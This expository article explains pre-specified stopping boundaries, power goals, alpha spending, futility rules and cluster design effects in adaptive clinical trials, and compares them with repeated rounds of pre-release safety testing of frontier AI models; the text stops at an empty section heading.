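# Fixing stopping rules and power goals in advance, in adaptive clinical trials and in safety testing of frontier AI models before release

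## Why repeated testing needs rules made in advance

The organisers of an adaptive clinical trial may modify it while it is running, based on interim results, in ways they wrote down before it started. For example, they may stop early or drop a dose. The written plan matters because people who repeatedly check accumulating data, and decide each time whether to continue, find apparent successes more often than their significance level suggests. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, are in a similar position when they test a model for safety, adjust it and test it again before release.

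### A trial with two arms

Between June 1972 and October 1974, a trial enrolled patients with advanced non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, to compare two drug combinations. CP consisted of cytoxan and prednisone, and CVP added vincristine. The main criterion was whether the tumour shrank. By the end, 23 of 67 patients on CP had responded (34%) and 31 of 59 on CVP (53%). Pocock (1978) used these data in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* to show how hard it can be to tell whether such a difference is real.

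Statisticians usually use a hypothesis test. They assume that the two treatments are equally effective and calculate how often chance in assigning patients to groups would alone produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. This probability is the P value, and for the final lymphoma figures it is about 0.04. Before the trial, the investigators choose a cut-off, alpha, most often 0.05, and they call a difference statistically significant if P falls below it. If the treatments are equally effective, a single test with this cut-off will still declare a difference in 5% of trials. Concluding that something works when it does not is called a type I error. The 5% is the rate of such errors over many trials of equal treatments, not the probability that a particular significant result is wrong.

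A test can also miss a real difference. Power is the probability that a test reaches the favourable conclusion when that conclusion is true. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary to the standard guideline for reporting randomised trials, advises making a trial large enough to have high power to detect a clinically important difference. If the true response rates in the lymphoma trial were 35% and 55%, a test with 63 patients in each group would be significant only a little more than 60% of the time. Power of 80% would take about 95 patients per group, and 90% about 125. Alpha, the difference worth detecting and the power goal together determine the sample size. These calculations assume that the investigators will test once, at the end.

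### Repeated looks at the same data

Few investigators wait until a trial ends to analyse its data. Patients keep entering the trial, and if one treatment is clearly worse, it is hard to justify giving it to the next patient. An analysis made while the trial is still running is called an interim analysis, or a look. Pocock reported a survey of 40 cancer trials from the 1970s. In 34 of them the organisers had specified the number of patients beforehand, which suggests a single analysis at a fixed size. Yet 33 had already analysed their results mid-course, most often every four or six months. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

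Pocock supposed that the lymphoma trial had been analysed five times, once after about every 25 patients. At the first analysis, 21% of patients on CP and 45% on CVP had responded. By the third, the rates were nearly equal, at 45% and 47%. The gap then widened, and at the fifth analysis P was below 0.05 for the first time. An organiser with no stopping rule could have stopped there and announced a significant result. If the fifth result had not been significant, the organiser could have recruited another 25 patients and tested again.

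Each look at the data is another opportunity for a significant difference to arise by chance. Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and Rowe worked out the consequences in 1969, and McPherson explained them to doctors in a two-page note in 1974. In *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, Gluud and Thorlund (2025) credit the note with making the problem understandable to people without statistical training. If investigators test at the 5% level at each of five equally spaced looks and stop at the first significant result, the type I error is about 14%. Pocock's table and *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* both give this figure. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* cites simulations with a similar result. They ran a first test on ten observations, then up to four more tests with ten observations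 added each time, and got false positives in up to 14.3% of cases. The type I error rises to 19% with ten looks, a figure that *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* mistakenly gives for five interim analyses.

The overall chance of a false positive grows more slowly with each look, because successive looks share most of their data. At the fifth of five equal looks, four fifths of the patients were already included at the fourth. In the standard model, the correlation between the test statistics at look *i* and a later look *j* is √(*i*/*j*), which is 0.89 for the fourth and fifth looks. A difference that is not significant at the fourth look will therefore probably not be significant at the fifth. But with a fixed cut-off and no limit on the number of looks, a significant result will eventually appear even if the treatments are identical.

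Pocock remarked that this leaves an unscrupulous investigator plenty of room to demonstrate an advance in cancer treatment. But scrupulous researchers can also go wrong. Researchers who add participants after a disappointing result and test again often regard this as a legitimate way to raise power, according to *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N*. The added data and the extra tests do raise the chance of detecting a real effect, but the researchers are wrong to keep the 5% cut-off as if they had tested only once.

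The remedy is a stricter cut-off at each look. For five looks, Pocock calculated that P must fall below 0.0158 for the overall error to stay at 5%. The lymphoma trial never reached that, and Pocock called the advantage of CVP interesting but inconclusive. This correction is the reason why the plan has to come first: 0.0158 is right for five looks and wrong for six, so nobody can calculate the cut-off until somebody has fixed the number of looks. (Other ways of setting these stopping boundaries allow more freedom in timing, but they too need a rule made beforehand.)

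### Repeated attempts on fresh data

An investigator may also start again from nothing, with new patients and perhaps a new drug. Now the tests share no data. If the drug in each attempt is useless, each attempt avoids a false success with probability 1 − α, and *k* independent attempts all avoid one with probability (1 − α)^*k*. The chance of at least one false success is therefore

1 − (1 − α)^*k*.

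With alpha at 5% and ten attempts, this comes to 40%. The table shows these values beside Pocock's figures for repeated looks, all for tests at the 5% level.

| Number of tests | At least one false success, looks at one growing data set | At least one false success, independent attempts on fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
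| 100 | 37% | 99% |

*Performing multiple test in a single experiment* illustrates the last row with 100 ineffective drugs, each compared with a placebo. About five will appear to work. The error rate per comparison is still the planned 5%, and someone who reads the report on a single drug will see nothing wrong. But the probability of at least one false success in the whole programme rises with the number of drugs tested, so the reader needs to know that number to judge it.

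### The choices open to an analyst

An analyst who has seen the data can still choose when to stop testing, which outcome to treat as the main one, which subgroup of patients to report and which attempt to publish. Each of these choices can turn a disappointing result into a favourable one without anyone falsifying the data.

A cancer trial may record tumour shrinkage, survival, time free of disease and toxicity. Pocock warned that some of these will probably show significant differences while others do not, and advised investigators to give one of them primary importance. They also need to specify how that outcome will be measured and analysed. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* gives an example in which the outcome "depression" is defined by a particular rating scale, its total score, the proportion of patients whose score falls by at least half, and the date of the measurement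 that counts, eight weeks after randomisation. The same trial also measures depression at two, four and six weeks, so an analyst with a plan that did not specify the week could pick the best of the four results. Comparisons of registered and published outcomes have found important discrepancies, often in favour of significant results. A precise plan removes this choice, provided that readers can obtain the plan and compare it with the report.

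Testing several subgroups is like making repeated attempts at the same test. If an analyst divides the patients into ten age bands and tests each separately, each test uses fresh data, and a treatment that does nothing has the 40% chance shown in the table of producing at least one false positive. Naming the subgroups in the plan prevents the analyst from picking a favorable one afterwards and lets the statistician correct for the number of subgroups. The analyst may still explore others later, but any effect found that way is a hypothesis to test in the next trial.

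Pre-specification does least to prevent selective publication. A company could run ten trials of a useless drug, follow a flawless plan exactly in each, and publish only the one that succeeded. None of the plans would reveal the other nine trials. Someone outside the company must hold a record of every trial, made before its result was known. Providing this record is one purpose of pre-registration, in which researchers deposit a dated plan with a third party.

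Safety tests of AI models also leave many choices to the analyst. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran about 60,000 scored evaluations of six leading models on four safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and listed 29 analysis choices that a researcher could have made differently. Removing the multiple-choice options from the same questions typically shifted measured safety by 5 to 20 percentage points, and could raise a model's score on a test of social bias from 90% to 99%. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, since a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while another language model judged the open-ended ones. Even so, the question format could decide whether a model meets a developer's 95% acceptance threshold. In a separate check, Gringras rescored responses with a simple keyword method for spotting refusals, which would have produced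 spurious, reversed or overstated results for four of five exploratory findings.

Gringras registered the main study in advance, a practice that the paper describes as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. A plan made in advance prevents a researcher from choosing a measure by its result, but it does not ensure that the measure is a good one. The items originally chosen to measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, turned out not to measure any safety property, and Gringras had to add a proper sycophancy benchmark in an addendum.

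### Changing course according to plan

A trial can set its rules in advance and still change course. *Adaptive designs in clinical trials* (Pallmann, Bedding and colleagues, 2018) describes the traditional sequence as design, conduct and analysis. In an adaptive trial, the investigators also review the data at scheduled points during the trial and make changes that the plan already provides for. One example in the paper is TAILoR, which tested the drug telmisartan against insulin resistance in people with HIV. It began with three doses and a control group. When half of the planned maximum of 336 patients had results, the investigators dropped the two lower doses as unpromising and continued with the highest. If they had improvised that decision after seeing the results, readers would have had to guess what they might have done with different results.

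The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which medicines regulators and drug companies agree common standards, published the draft guideline *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* in 2025. The draft reserves the term "adaptive design" for trials whose possible modifications are in the protocol before the trial begins. A change that a monitoring committee proposes because of unexpected interim results does not qualify, even if it is sensible. Under the draft, the plan should specify the number and timing of interim analyses, the kind of change they may trigger, the expected rule for deciding on that change, and the statistical methods before the first patient enters. If the trial may select a treatment or patient population midway, the plan must specify every candidate.

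ICH notes that if investigators adjust the sample size according to the treatment effect seen so far, analysing the trial as though its design were fixed can more than double the type I error. Early stopping also tends to exaggerate the estimated treatment effect, because a trial is most likely to stop when the data happen to look unusually good. A stopping rule with a corrected cut-off controls the type I error but does not remove this exaggeration, so statisticians need separate methods to reduce it.

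### The release of a frontier model

To build a frontier model, a developer trains a very large neural network on text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous ones. The developer saves many versions, called snapshots, during training and eventually proposes one version, the candidate, for release. The developer then runs safety tests on the candidate. One test might consist of several hundred requests for help making a weapon, scored by the share the model refuses. Another might measure how well the model can break into computer systems. The developer compares each result with an acceptance threshold, the result a candidate must reach to pass. A round is one complete run of the tests on one candidate. After a failed round, the developer can retrain the model, choose a different snapshot or add safeguards, then test again, usually with no stated limit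 on the number of rounds. When the developer releases a model, it typically publishes a system card, a report on the model's capabilities and safety tests.

In safety testing, the counterpart of a type I error is a false pass, in which an unsafe model passes the tests. If the tests pass an unsafe model 5% of the time, and a developer submits ten unsafe models, each to fresh and independent tests, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes, the same as for ten useless drugs. But a drug stays the same from one interim analysis to the next, whereas developers change their models between rounds, with good reason, since much of the point of testing is to find and fix faults. A pass in the sixth round may mean that the model has become safer, but it may also be due to luck or to adjusting the model until it suited those particular tests. How well a limit on rounds, with thresholds fixed in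 advance, can serve as a stopping rule for releases depends on how well one can tell these explanations apart.

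## Fixing the number of looks and the stopping boundary in a trial

In a group sequential trial, one of the oldest adaptive designs, the investigators analyse the data after each group of patients and stop early if the result crosses a boundary calculated before the trial began. The designers have to decide when to analyse the data, how strong a result must be to stop the trial, whether a weak result should also stop it, who may see the interim data, and how to estimate the effect afterwards.

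Suppose a trial randomly assigns up to 600 patients, half to a new drug and half to the standard treatment, and counts how many recover within 30 days. The designers expect 45% to recover on the standard treatment and hope for 58% on the new drug. They set a two-sided alpha of 5%, so the 5% covers false findings of harm as well as of benefit.

### Choosing when to look

More looks give more chances to stop early. Going from one analysis to two saves the most patients on average, and looks beyond about five save few more. But staff must collect, check and clean the data before each look. The designers of the 600-patient trial choose five looks, one after every 120 patients.

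ICH warns that an adaptive design may be a poor choice when patients enrol quickly compared with the time it takes to measure the outcome. If 120 patients a month enter this trial, another 120 will have started treatment by the time the first 120 have reached day 30. If all 600 enter in the first month, an interim analysis cannot spare anyone the worse treatment.

The need for safety data limits how early the first look can come. At the second look, 120 patients have taken the new drug. If the drug causes a serious side effect in one patient in a hundred, there is a 30% chance (0.99^120) that none of them has had it. After the full 300 patients on the drug, that chance is 5%. Doctors therefore learn less about harms from a trial that stops early for benefit, and also less about secondary outcomes and particular groups of patients. ICH asks sponsors, the companies or institutions responsible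 for trials, to time the looks so that even the earliest stop leaves enough patients, followed for long enough, to weigh benefits against risks. For preventive vaccines, and for drugs that people will take for years for conditions that do not threaten life, this may rule out an early look. Early stopping is more common where the main outcome is survival, because the ethical reasons for stopping are stronger.

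### Choosing a boundary

At each look, the statistician calculates *z* by dividing the observed difference between the groups by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance. In a trial with a single analysis, a *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 corresponds to P below 0.05. With five looks the cut-off has to be higher, and the extra strictness can be distributed across the looks in many ways.

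Pocock's boundary is the same at every look. For five looks it is 2.41, which corresponds to the P value of 0.0158 that Pocock applied to the lymphoma trial. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary in 1979 that starts very high and falls. At look *k* of five it is

2.04 × √(5/*k*).

In the 600-patient trial, if about half of all patients recover, the O'Brien-Fleming boundary amounts to stopping at any look where one group is ahead by at least 25 recoveries. That lead is very large among the first 120 patients but moderate among all 600. Pocock's boundary requires a smaller lead at the first look, and the required lead grows as the trial continues.

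| Look | Patients so far | Pocock: *z* | Pocock: lead needed | O'Brien-Fleming: *z* | O'Brien-Fleming: P | O'Brien-Fleming: lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 2.41 | 14 | 4.56 | 0.000005 | 25 |
| 2 | 240 | 2.41 | 19 | 3.23 | 0.0013 | 25 |
| 3 | 360 | 2.41 | 23 | 2.63 | 0.008 | 25 |
| 4 | 480 | 2.41 | 27 | 2.28 | 0.023 | 25 |
| 5 | 600 | 2.41 | 30 | 2.04 | 0.041 | 25 |

Both boundaries keep the type I error at 5% over the whole trial. Pocock's makes it much easier to stop early, so fewer patients receive the inferior treatment if the drug is very good. But its cut-off at the final analysis is higher. A final result of *z* = 2.2 would be significant in a trial with a single analysis and under O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, but not under Pocock's. To reach 90% power, a five-look Pocock design needs a maximum sample size about 21% larger than a trial with one analysis, while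 an O'Brien-Fleming design needs one only about 3% larger.

The O'Brien-Fleming boundary suits designers who want to stop early only for overwhelming results and otherwise lose almost nothing by looking at interim data. It also fits current regulatory thinking better than Pocock's boundary does. According to ICH, rules for stopping early typically require results that are highly persuasive in both the size of the estimated effect and the strength of the evidence. Pocock's boundary would allow a trial to stop on a lead of 14 recoveries among 120 patients, which would persuade few doctors to change their practice.

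### The trial at its successive looks

Suppose the results come in as follows.

| Look | Recovered on new drug | Recovered on standard treatment | Lead | Difference in percentage points | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 of 60 | 26 of 60 | 11 | 18.3 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 73 of 120 | 54 of 120 | 19 | 15.8 | 2.46 |
| 3 | 107 of 180 | 84 of 180 | 23 | 12.8 | 2.43 |
| 4 | 143 of 240 | 113 of 240 | 30 | 12.5 | 2.74 |

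Investigators without a stopping rule could stop at the first look, where P is 0.044, and announce that the drug raises the recovery rate by 18 percentage points. With Pocock's boundary, the trial stops at the second look, after 240 patients. With O'Brien and Fleming's, it falls two recoveries short of the boundary at the third look and stops at the fourth, after 480 patients.

Either planned stop is legitimate if the investigators chose its boundary in advance. If they waited until the second look to choose, they could pick Pocock's boundary when the early results were good and O'Brien and Fleming's when a final *z* of 2.2 fell short of Pocock's. A useless drug could then succeed by crossing either boundary, and the type I error would exceed 5%.

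### When the looks do not fall on schedule

The boundaries in the table assume five looks at equal intervals. In practice, committees meet on calendar dates and recruitment runs faster or slower than expected, so the amount of new data between looks varies. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets published a method for handling this, in which the designers fix in advance how quickly the trial may use up its alpha as data accumulate, instead of fixing the boundary at each look.

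Let *t* be the fraction of the planned data that has arrived, so that *t* = 0.4 after 240 of 600 patients. A spending function α(*t*) gives the total type I error that the trial may have used by then. It starts at 0 and reaches 5% when *t* = 1. One such function, which closely imitates the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, is

α(*t*) = 4 × [1 − Φ(2.24/√*t*)],

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. At each look the statistician works out how much alpha the function has released since the last look. The boundary is then the value of *z* at which a useless drug would have exactly that probability of crossing for the first time at this look.

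With five equal looks, the function has released about 0.0001% by the first look, 0.08% by the second, 0.8% by the third, 2.4% by the fourth and 5% by the last. The resulting boundaries are 4.88, 3.36, 2.68, 2.29 and 2.03. If the second meeting takes place late, after 300 patients instead of 240, *t* is 0.5, the function has released 0.3%, and the boundary for that look falls from 3.36 to 2.96. If the committee meets early, after 180 patients, the boundary rises to 3.93. The statistician calculates the later boundaries in the same way, from the looks that have actually taken place.

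The method allows an extra look, because the function limits the total error however many looks there are. But the designers must fix the function beforehand, and the timing of the looks must not depend on the results. If a committee sees a result just short of the boundary and therefore meets again two weeks later, the calculation no longer guarantees that the total error stays within 5%. The draft allows for such methods, and ICH gives the example of a committee whose meeting dates make the sample size at a look differ slightly from the target.

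### Stopping when success has become unlikely

A trial can also stop for futility, meaning that the drug is doing so poorly that the trial is unlikely to show a benefit. The designers of the 600-patient trial might decide to stop at the third look if the new drug has no more recoveries than the standard treatment. If the drug is no better than the standard treatment, about half of such trials would end there, without enrolling the last 240 patients. If it raises the recovery rate from 45% to 58%, fewer than one trial in a hundred would stop there by mistake.

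A futility rule slightly lowers the type I error, because it ends some trials of useless drugs that would later have crossed the boundary for success by luck. If the rule is binding, designers lower that boundary slightly to bring the type I error back to 5%. The committee must then obey the futility rule, because the type I error stays at 5% only if trials that meet the futility criterion stop. If the rule is nonbinding, designers calculate the boundary for success as if there were no futility rule, so the committee may continue such a trial without pushing the type I error above 5%.

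ICH generally recommends nonbinding futility rules, because the decision to give up on a drug is rarely mechanical. The committee may have reasons to continue besides the main outcome, such as fewer side effects than expected or promising results on another measure of efficacy. Rantell, Koch and Bretz (2025), who were in the group that drafted the guideline, report in *Development of the ICH E20 guideline on adaptive designs in clinical trials* that this was one of the easier points to agree on. Making a cautious rule binding would gain the sponsor almost nothing in the 600-patient trial with O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, because fewer than one in ten thousand trials of a useless drug would be level or behind at the third look and still succeed later. Making a more aggressive rule binding would gain more, but it would also stop more trials that the committee might have good reason to continue.

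### The people who see the interim results

If doctors in the trial learned that the new drug was well ahead, they might hesitate to enrol patients who could be assigned to the standard treatment. A small or unfavourable interim difference can do as much damage. ICH describes how investigators and patients may take it as proof that the drug does not work, after which recruitment slows and patients stop taking the treatment or drop out. Statistical corrections for the number of looks cannot account for such changes in behaviour when nobody has recorded them.

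An independent data monitoring committee therefore reviews the interim results in confidence. The committee's usual job is to protect the patients, but in an adaptive trial it can also apply the planned rules. Its members should have no conflicts of interest, no other role in the trial and no position with the sponsor. At least one should be a statistician experienced in interim monitoring and in the methods of the trial's design. A separate group of statisticians, ideally also from outside the sponsor, analyses the data and prepares the committee's reports. ICH strongly recommends that only these two groups see results broken down by treatment. Such results are not safe to share with the sponsor even if the treatments are labelled only "A" and "B". In trials where patients and doctors know who receives which treatment, the combined results can still be kept from them.

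The committee makes recommendations, and the decisions rest with designated people at the sponsor who are separate from the team running the trial. If the committee recommends stopping, it may give them the key efficacy and safety results. If it recommends continuing, they should be able to proceed without seeing any of those results. A written charter sets out the meeting schedule, report contents and confidentiality procedures. The sponsor should review the planned rules with the committee before the trial starts, so that its members understand and support them.

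Decisions made at interim looks can still reveal some information. When the 600-patient trial continues after its second look, anyone who knows the O'Brien-Fleming boundary can infer that neither treatment is ahead by 25 recoveries, which rules out little. A trial can reveal much more if it changes its sample size midway and the new size depends on the exact difference observed so far, because anyone who knows the formula and the new size can work backwards to the difference. ICH suggests using only a few possible sample sizes, so that a wide range of results leads to the same decision, and keeping the details of the rule in a confidential document instead of the protocol. At the end, the sponsor should compare the results from before and after each interim analysis, since a marked change may be a sign that the trial's conduct shifted.

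### Estimating the effect after an early stop

A trial that stops early for benefit can greatly overestimate that benefit. In the 600-patient trial, the O'Brien-Fleming boundary at the second look is a lead of 25 among 120 patients per group, or about 21 percentage points. If the true benefit is 13 points, a trial that stops there for benefit must overestimate it by at least about 8 points.

Pocock's boundary allows a trial to stop at the first look, when chance has a larger effect on the estimate. If the true benefit is 13 points, about one trial in six would stop there, and their estimates would average 27 points. The effect was milder in the example with actual results, where the trial stopped under Pocock's boundary at an estimate of 15.8 points, which would have fallen to 12.5 by the fourth look.

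One way to reduce this bias is to find the true effect that would, on average, produce the observed estimate under the trial's stopping rule. ICH wants sponsors to plan adjusted estimates and confidence intervals from the start, and expects the main estimate to have little or no bias. The draft is less specific about which bias it means, as researchers at the MRC Biostatistics Unit in Cambridge pointed out in their comments. One can calculate bias by averaging the estimates over all possible runs of the trial, including those that continue to the end, or only over the runs that stop at the same look. The figure of 27 points is an average over runs that stop at the same look, and the average over all runs is closer to the truth. An estimate that is nearly unbiased by one standard may be badly biased by the other, so the plan should state which one it uses.

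Removing bias can also make an estimate more variable. Mean squared error, a common measure of overall accuracy, is the variance of an estimate plus the square of its bias, and it can be higher for an adjusted estimate than for an unadjusted one. The MRC Biostatistics Unit would therefore accept the unadjusted estimate where theory or simulation shows that its bias is negligible. In practice, too little adjustment is the more common problem. In a systematic review, the unit's researchers found that very few adaptive trials had reported an adjusted estimate.

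Investigators usually collect more outcomes after the data cutoff for the interim analysis that stops a trial. ICH asks the sponsor to report both that interim result and the final analysis of all the data. If the benefit is noticeably smaller in the final analysis, the sponsor should look for an explanation.

### How far a trial may depart from its plan

The E20 draft is stricter about writing rules down than about following them. Whether the committee must follow the "anticipated" rule for an adaptation depends on the statistical method. Some methods give valid results even if the committee departs from the rule, and ICH generally prefers these. The draft's example is a trial that will continue with the more effective of two doses. At the interim analysis the doses look equally effective, but the higher one has an unexpected safety problem. A sensible committee would choose the lower dose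 regardless of the rule. The plan should acknowledge that such departures are possible and list the factors that might lead to them. If the method is valid only when everyone follows the rule, the protocol has to explain that following it is important.

A committee may let a trial continue after it has crossed the boundary for early success, perhaps to collect more safety data, without raising the type I error rate. But it may not declare success before the trial crosses the boundary, even if the results look convincing, because that would raise the error rate.

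The MRC Biostatistics Unit worried that the word "anticipated" is too loose, because a sponsor could justify an adaptive design persuasively and then run a very different trial. The unit proposed that sponsors simulate the consequences of departing from the rules as well as of following them. These simulations run thousands of imaginary trials on a computer under stated assumptions. If the imaginary drug has no effect, the proportion of trials that end in success estimates the type I error. ICH already asks for simulations where they are critical to understanding a design, with a simpler design for comparison and a plausible range of assumptions about the drug, the patients and recruitment. Adding departures from the plan to that range seems a modest extension, and it would show how much the flexibility affects the trial's error rates.

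ICH also wants sponsors to limit the number and complexity of adaptations in a confirmatory trial, one intended to establish that a treatment works. A sponsor who makes several decisions within one trial loses the chance to stop between trials and think about what the earlier results mean. For instance, a trial that chooses between two doses midway can be useful if earlier trials have narrowed the choice to those two, but it is a poor substitute for those earlier trials because the best dose may be neither. Having many adaptations also makes the final result harder to interpret and creates more opportunities for interim results to leak. According to Rantell and colleagues' summary, European regulators similarly held in 2007 that too many adaptations turn a confirmatory trial into an exploratory one.

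### Objections to the draft and its status

The draft ICH E20 guideline requires sponsors to give a "clear and compelling justification" for an adaptive design, including a comparison with alternatives such as a fixed design. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) received 22 comments on the draft. Most of the industry welcomed a common standard, but the European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA) and a group of industry statisticians objected that sponsors don't have to justify fixed designs in the same way. The statisticians also feared that even ordinary group sequential designs would now require documented simulations.

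In EMA's *Overview of comments received* (2026), EFPIA pointed out that a fixed design has its own risks. Without an interim analysis, investigators may discover only at the end that they should have stopped for futility long before, and that their patients could have had a better treatment. EFPIA suggested that sponsors should often have to justify not adapting. The MRC Biostatistics Unit, which does not sell drugs, also asked for equal scrutiny of fixed designs, particularly where the designers are unsure of their assumptions.

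The objection is strong for group sequential trials. Statisticians can calculate the error rates of the 600-patient trial almost as exactly as those of a fixed trial, and even the draft states that a carefully planned early-stopping rule may add "minimal uncertainty". The case for extra justification is stronger when a trial may change its doses, patients and sample size together, because the calculations or the confidentiality can fail in more ways. EFPIA asked the drafters to describe group sequential designs as well understood. The Cambridge researchers were wary of that phrase because an earlier American draft had used it and unintentionally discouraged all other designs.

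EFPIA also criticised the repeated use of "anticipated", saying that readers cannot tell whether a plan is a firm design or a range of options. It added that methods that allow a committee to depart from its rules may have to be so conservative that the adaptive design loses the efficiency it was chosen for. EMA is passing the comments to the working group that is revising the draft.

The guideline is years behind its original schedule. Slides by Dragalin (2020) gave November 2021 as the target for a draft and 2023 for the final version. The draft appeared in June 2025, and that month Rantell and colleagues said that no date had been set for the final text. After the ICH Assembly of June 2026, *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026) listed three efficacy guidelines that had advanced, but E20 was not among them. The Assembly met again in Prague on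 17 and 18 November 2026 and adopted Q1, a guideline on how long drugs remain stable in storage. The meeting summaries on GMP Publishing's *ICH* news page and in RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* report that decision but do not mention E20, although GMP Publishing notes that ICH made other announcements. The adoption of E20 is therefore unconfirmed, and its provisions must still be treated as a draft. Even a final version would not be legally binding in the European Union, where sponsors may depart from such guidelines if they justify doing so.

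## Fixing the power goal, the stages and the cluster sizes

A stopping boundary limits how often a useless treatment succeeds in a trial, while the power goal limits how often a good one fails and largely determines how many patients the trial needs. If a trial runs in clinics or villages, the designers must also decide how many to include and how many people to enrol in each. Some designs let investigators change the sample size midway, and one lets them change the treatment, but the plan must then state how to calculate the change.

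### From a power goal to a sample size

Suppose that a proportion *p*₀ of patients recover on the standard treatment and *p*₁ on the new one. With a two-sided alpha of 5% and a single analysis at the end, each group needs about

(1.96 + *b*)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

patients, where *b* is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%. The squared term is 7.85 for 80% power and 10.5 for 90%, so the higher goal takes about a third more patients.

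For the 600-patient trial of the previous section, which compares 45% with 58%, the formula gives 229 patients per group for 80% power and 306 for 90%. With 300 per group and five looks under the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, the trial has just under 90% power. But if the true benefit is half the hoped-for 13 percentage points, the same trial has only about 35% power, and reaching 80% would take about 920 patients per group. A power goal therefore means little unless the plan also states the effect the trial should be able to detect.

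### Patients who share a clinic

The formula treats patients as independent of one another. Patients of one clinic share its staff, its equipment and often a neighbourhood, so their outcomes tend to be alike, and the twentieth patient adds less information than the first. Statisticians describe this likeness by the intracluster correlation ρ, the share of all variation in the outcome that lies between clusters. If a trial assigns whole clusters of *m* people to one treatment or the other, it needs more patients than the formula gives by a factor of

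1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

which statisticians call the design effect.

Suppose the 600-patient trial randomises 30 clinics with 20 patients each, and ρ is 0.05. The design effect is 1.95, so the 600 patients give only as much information as 308 independent ones, and power falls from about 90% to 63%. Doubling the number of clinics to 60 restores it to 90%. Doubling the number of patients in each of the 30 clinics also adds 600 patients, but it raises the design effect to 2.95 and the power only to 75%. However many patients the 30 clinics enrol, they give no more information than 30/0.05 = 600 independent patients would. A plan that fixes only the total number of patients therefore does not fix the power.

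Cluster sizes of 20 and a correlation of 0.05 are realistic planning values. *Effect of couple-based health education on male-partners knowledge and attitude* reports a trial in southern Ethiopia that used both, with small administrative areas as clusters. The investigators also surveyed each area before the programme began, which let them multiply the sample size by 0.83 and reduced the overall factor to about 1.6.

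Even a tiny correlation within clusters can raise the number of people a trial needs. *Heart Matters*, the protocol of a trial to reduce cardiovascular risk in a rural African American community, calculates that 102 people would give 80% power to detect a 1.8 kg difference in weight change. Allowing for a correlation of 0.01 among members of the same organisation raised this to 140. The protocol then sets a recruitment target of 120 to allow for 15% dropping out. That is enough to end with 102 people, but ending with 140 would take about 165 recruits, so the planners seem to have omitted their own correction for clustering.

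### Changing the sample size midway

Designers often have to guess the quantities in these formulas. ICH distinguishes the treatment effect from nuisance parameters, which affect the sample size but are not what the trial is about. Examples are the recovery rate on the standard treatment and the standard deviation of a measured outcome. If the standard deviation of weight change turned out to be 4 kg instead of the 3.2 kg assumed in *Heart Matters*, the trial would need 56% more people.

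A statistician can estimate the standard deviation from the combined data, without knowing who received which treatment, and use it to adjust the sample size. This blinded adaptation does not reveal which group is doing better, and the usual final test may still be valid in a reasonably large trial of whether one treatment beats another on a measured outcome. The test can be invalid in a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that a treatment is not much worse than an existing one. ICH still wants the plan to include the rule for changing the sample size, so that readers can be more confident that nobody chose the new size after seeing results by treatment.

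An unblinded adaptation uses the treatment effect observed so far, usually through conditional power. This is the probability that the final test will succeed, given the data already collected and an assumption about the remaining patients. Suppose halfway through the 600-patient trial, 77 of 150 patients have recovered on the new drug and 67 of 150 on the standard treatment. If the true benefit is the 13 percentage points the designers hoped for, conditional power for a single final test is still 74%. If it is the 6.7 points observed so far, conditional power is 32%, and raising it to 80% would take about 1,660 patients in total.

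ICH therefore asks sponsors to fix and justify a minimum and a maximum sample size before the trial. The minimum, like the limit on how early a trial may stop, ensures enough data on safety. The maximum limits how many patients the trial exposes to the treatment and how small an effect it can declare significant. A difference of about 8 percentage points reaches significance with 600 patients, and a difference of about 6 points does with 1,000. If doctors would not change practice for a 6-point difference, a larger trial only makes an unimportant result significant. With a maximum of 1,000, conditional power in the example rises to 57% if the observed trend is real, and the investigators have to accept that level of power.

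Analysing such a trial as though its size had been fixed can more than double the type I error, because the ordinary test gives each stage a weight in proportion to its number of patients. After a lucky first stage, a small second stage preserves the luck. After an unlucky one, a very large second stage drowns it out. An investigator who always picks the most favourable size, from stopping at once to recruiting without limit, raises the probability of falsely finding a benefit from 2.5% to

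0.025 + e^(−1.96²/2)/4,

which is about 6.2%.

The remedy is to fix the weights instead of the size. If the plan gives the two halves of the trial equal weight, the final statistic is (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2, where *z*₁ comes from the first 300 patients and *z*₂ from all later ones. For a useless drug, *z*₂ has the same distribution whether the second stage has 300 patients or 700, so the choice of size cannot affect the error rate, even if the committee departs from the planned rule. The drawback is that each patient in an enlarged second stage counts for less than one in the first. In the example, this lowers conditional power with 1,000 patients only from 57% to 56%.

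### Changing the treatment midway

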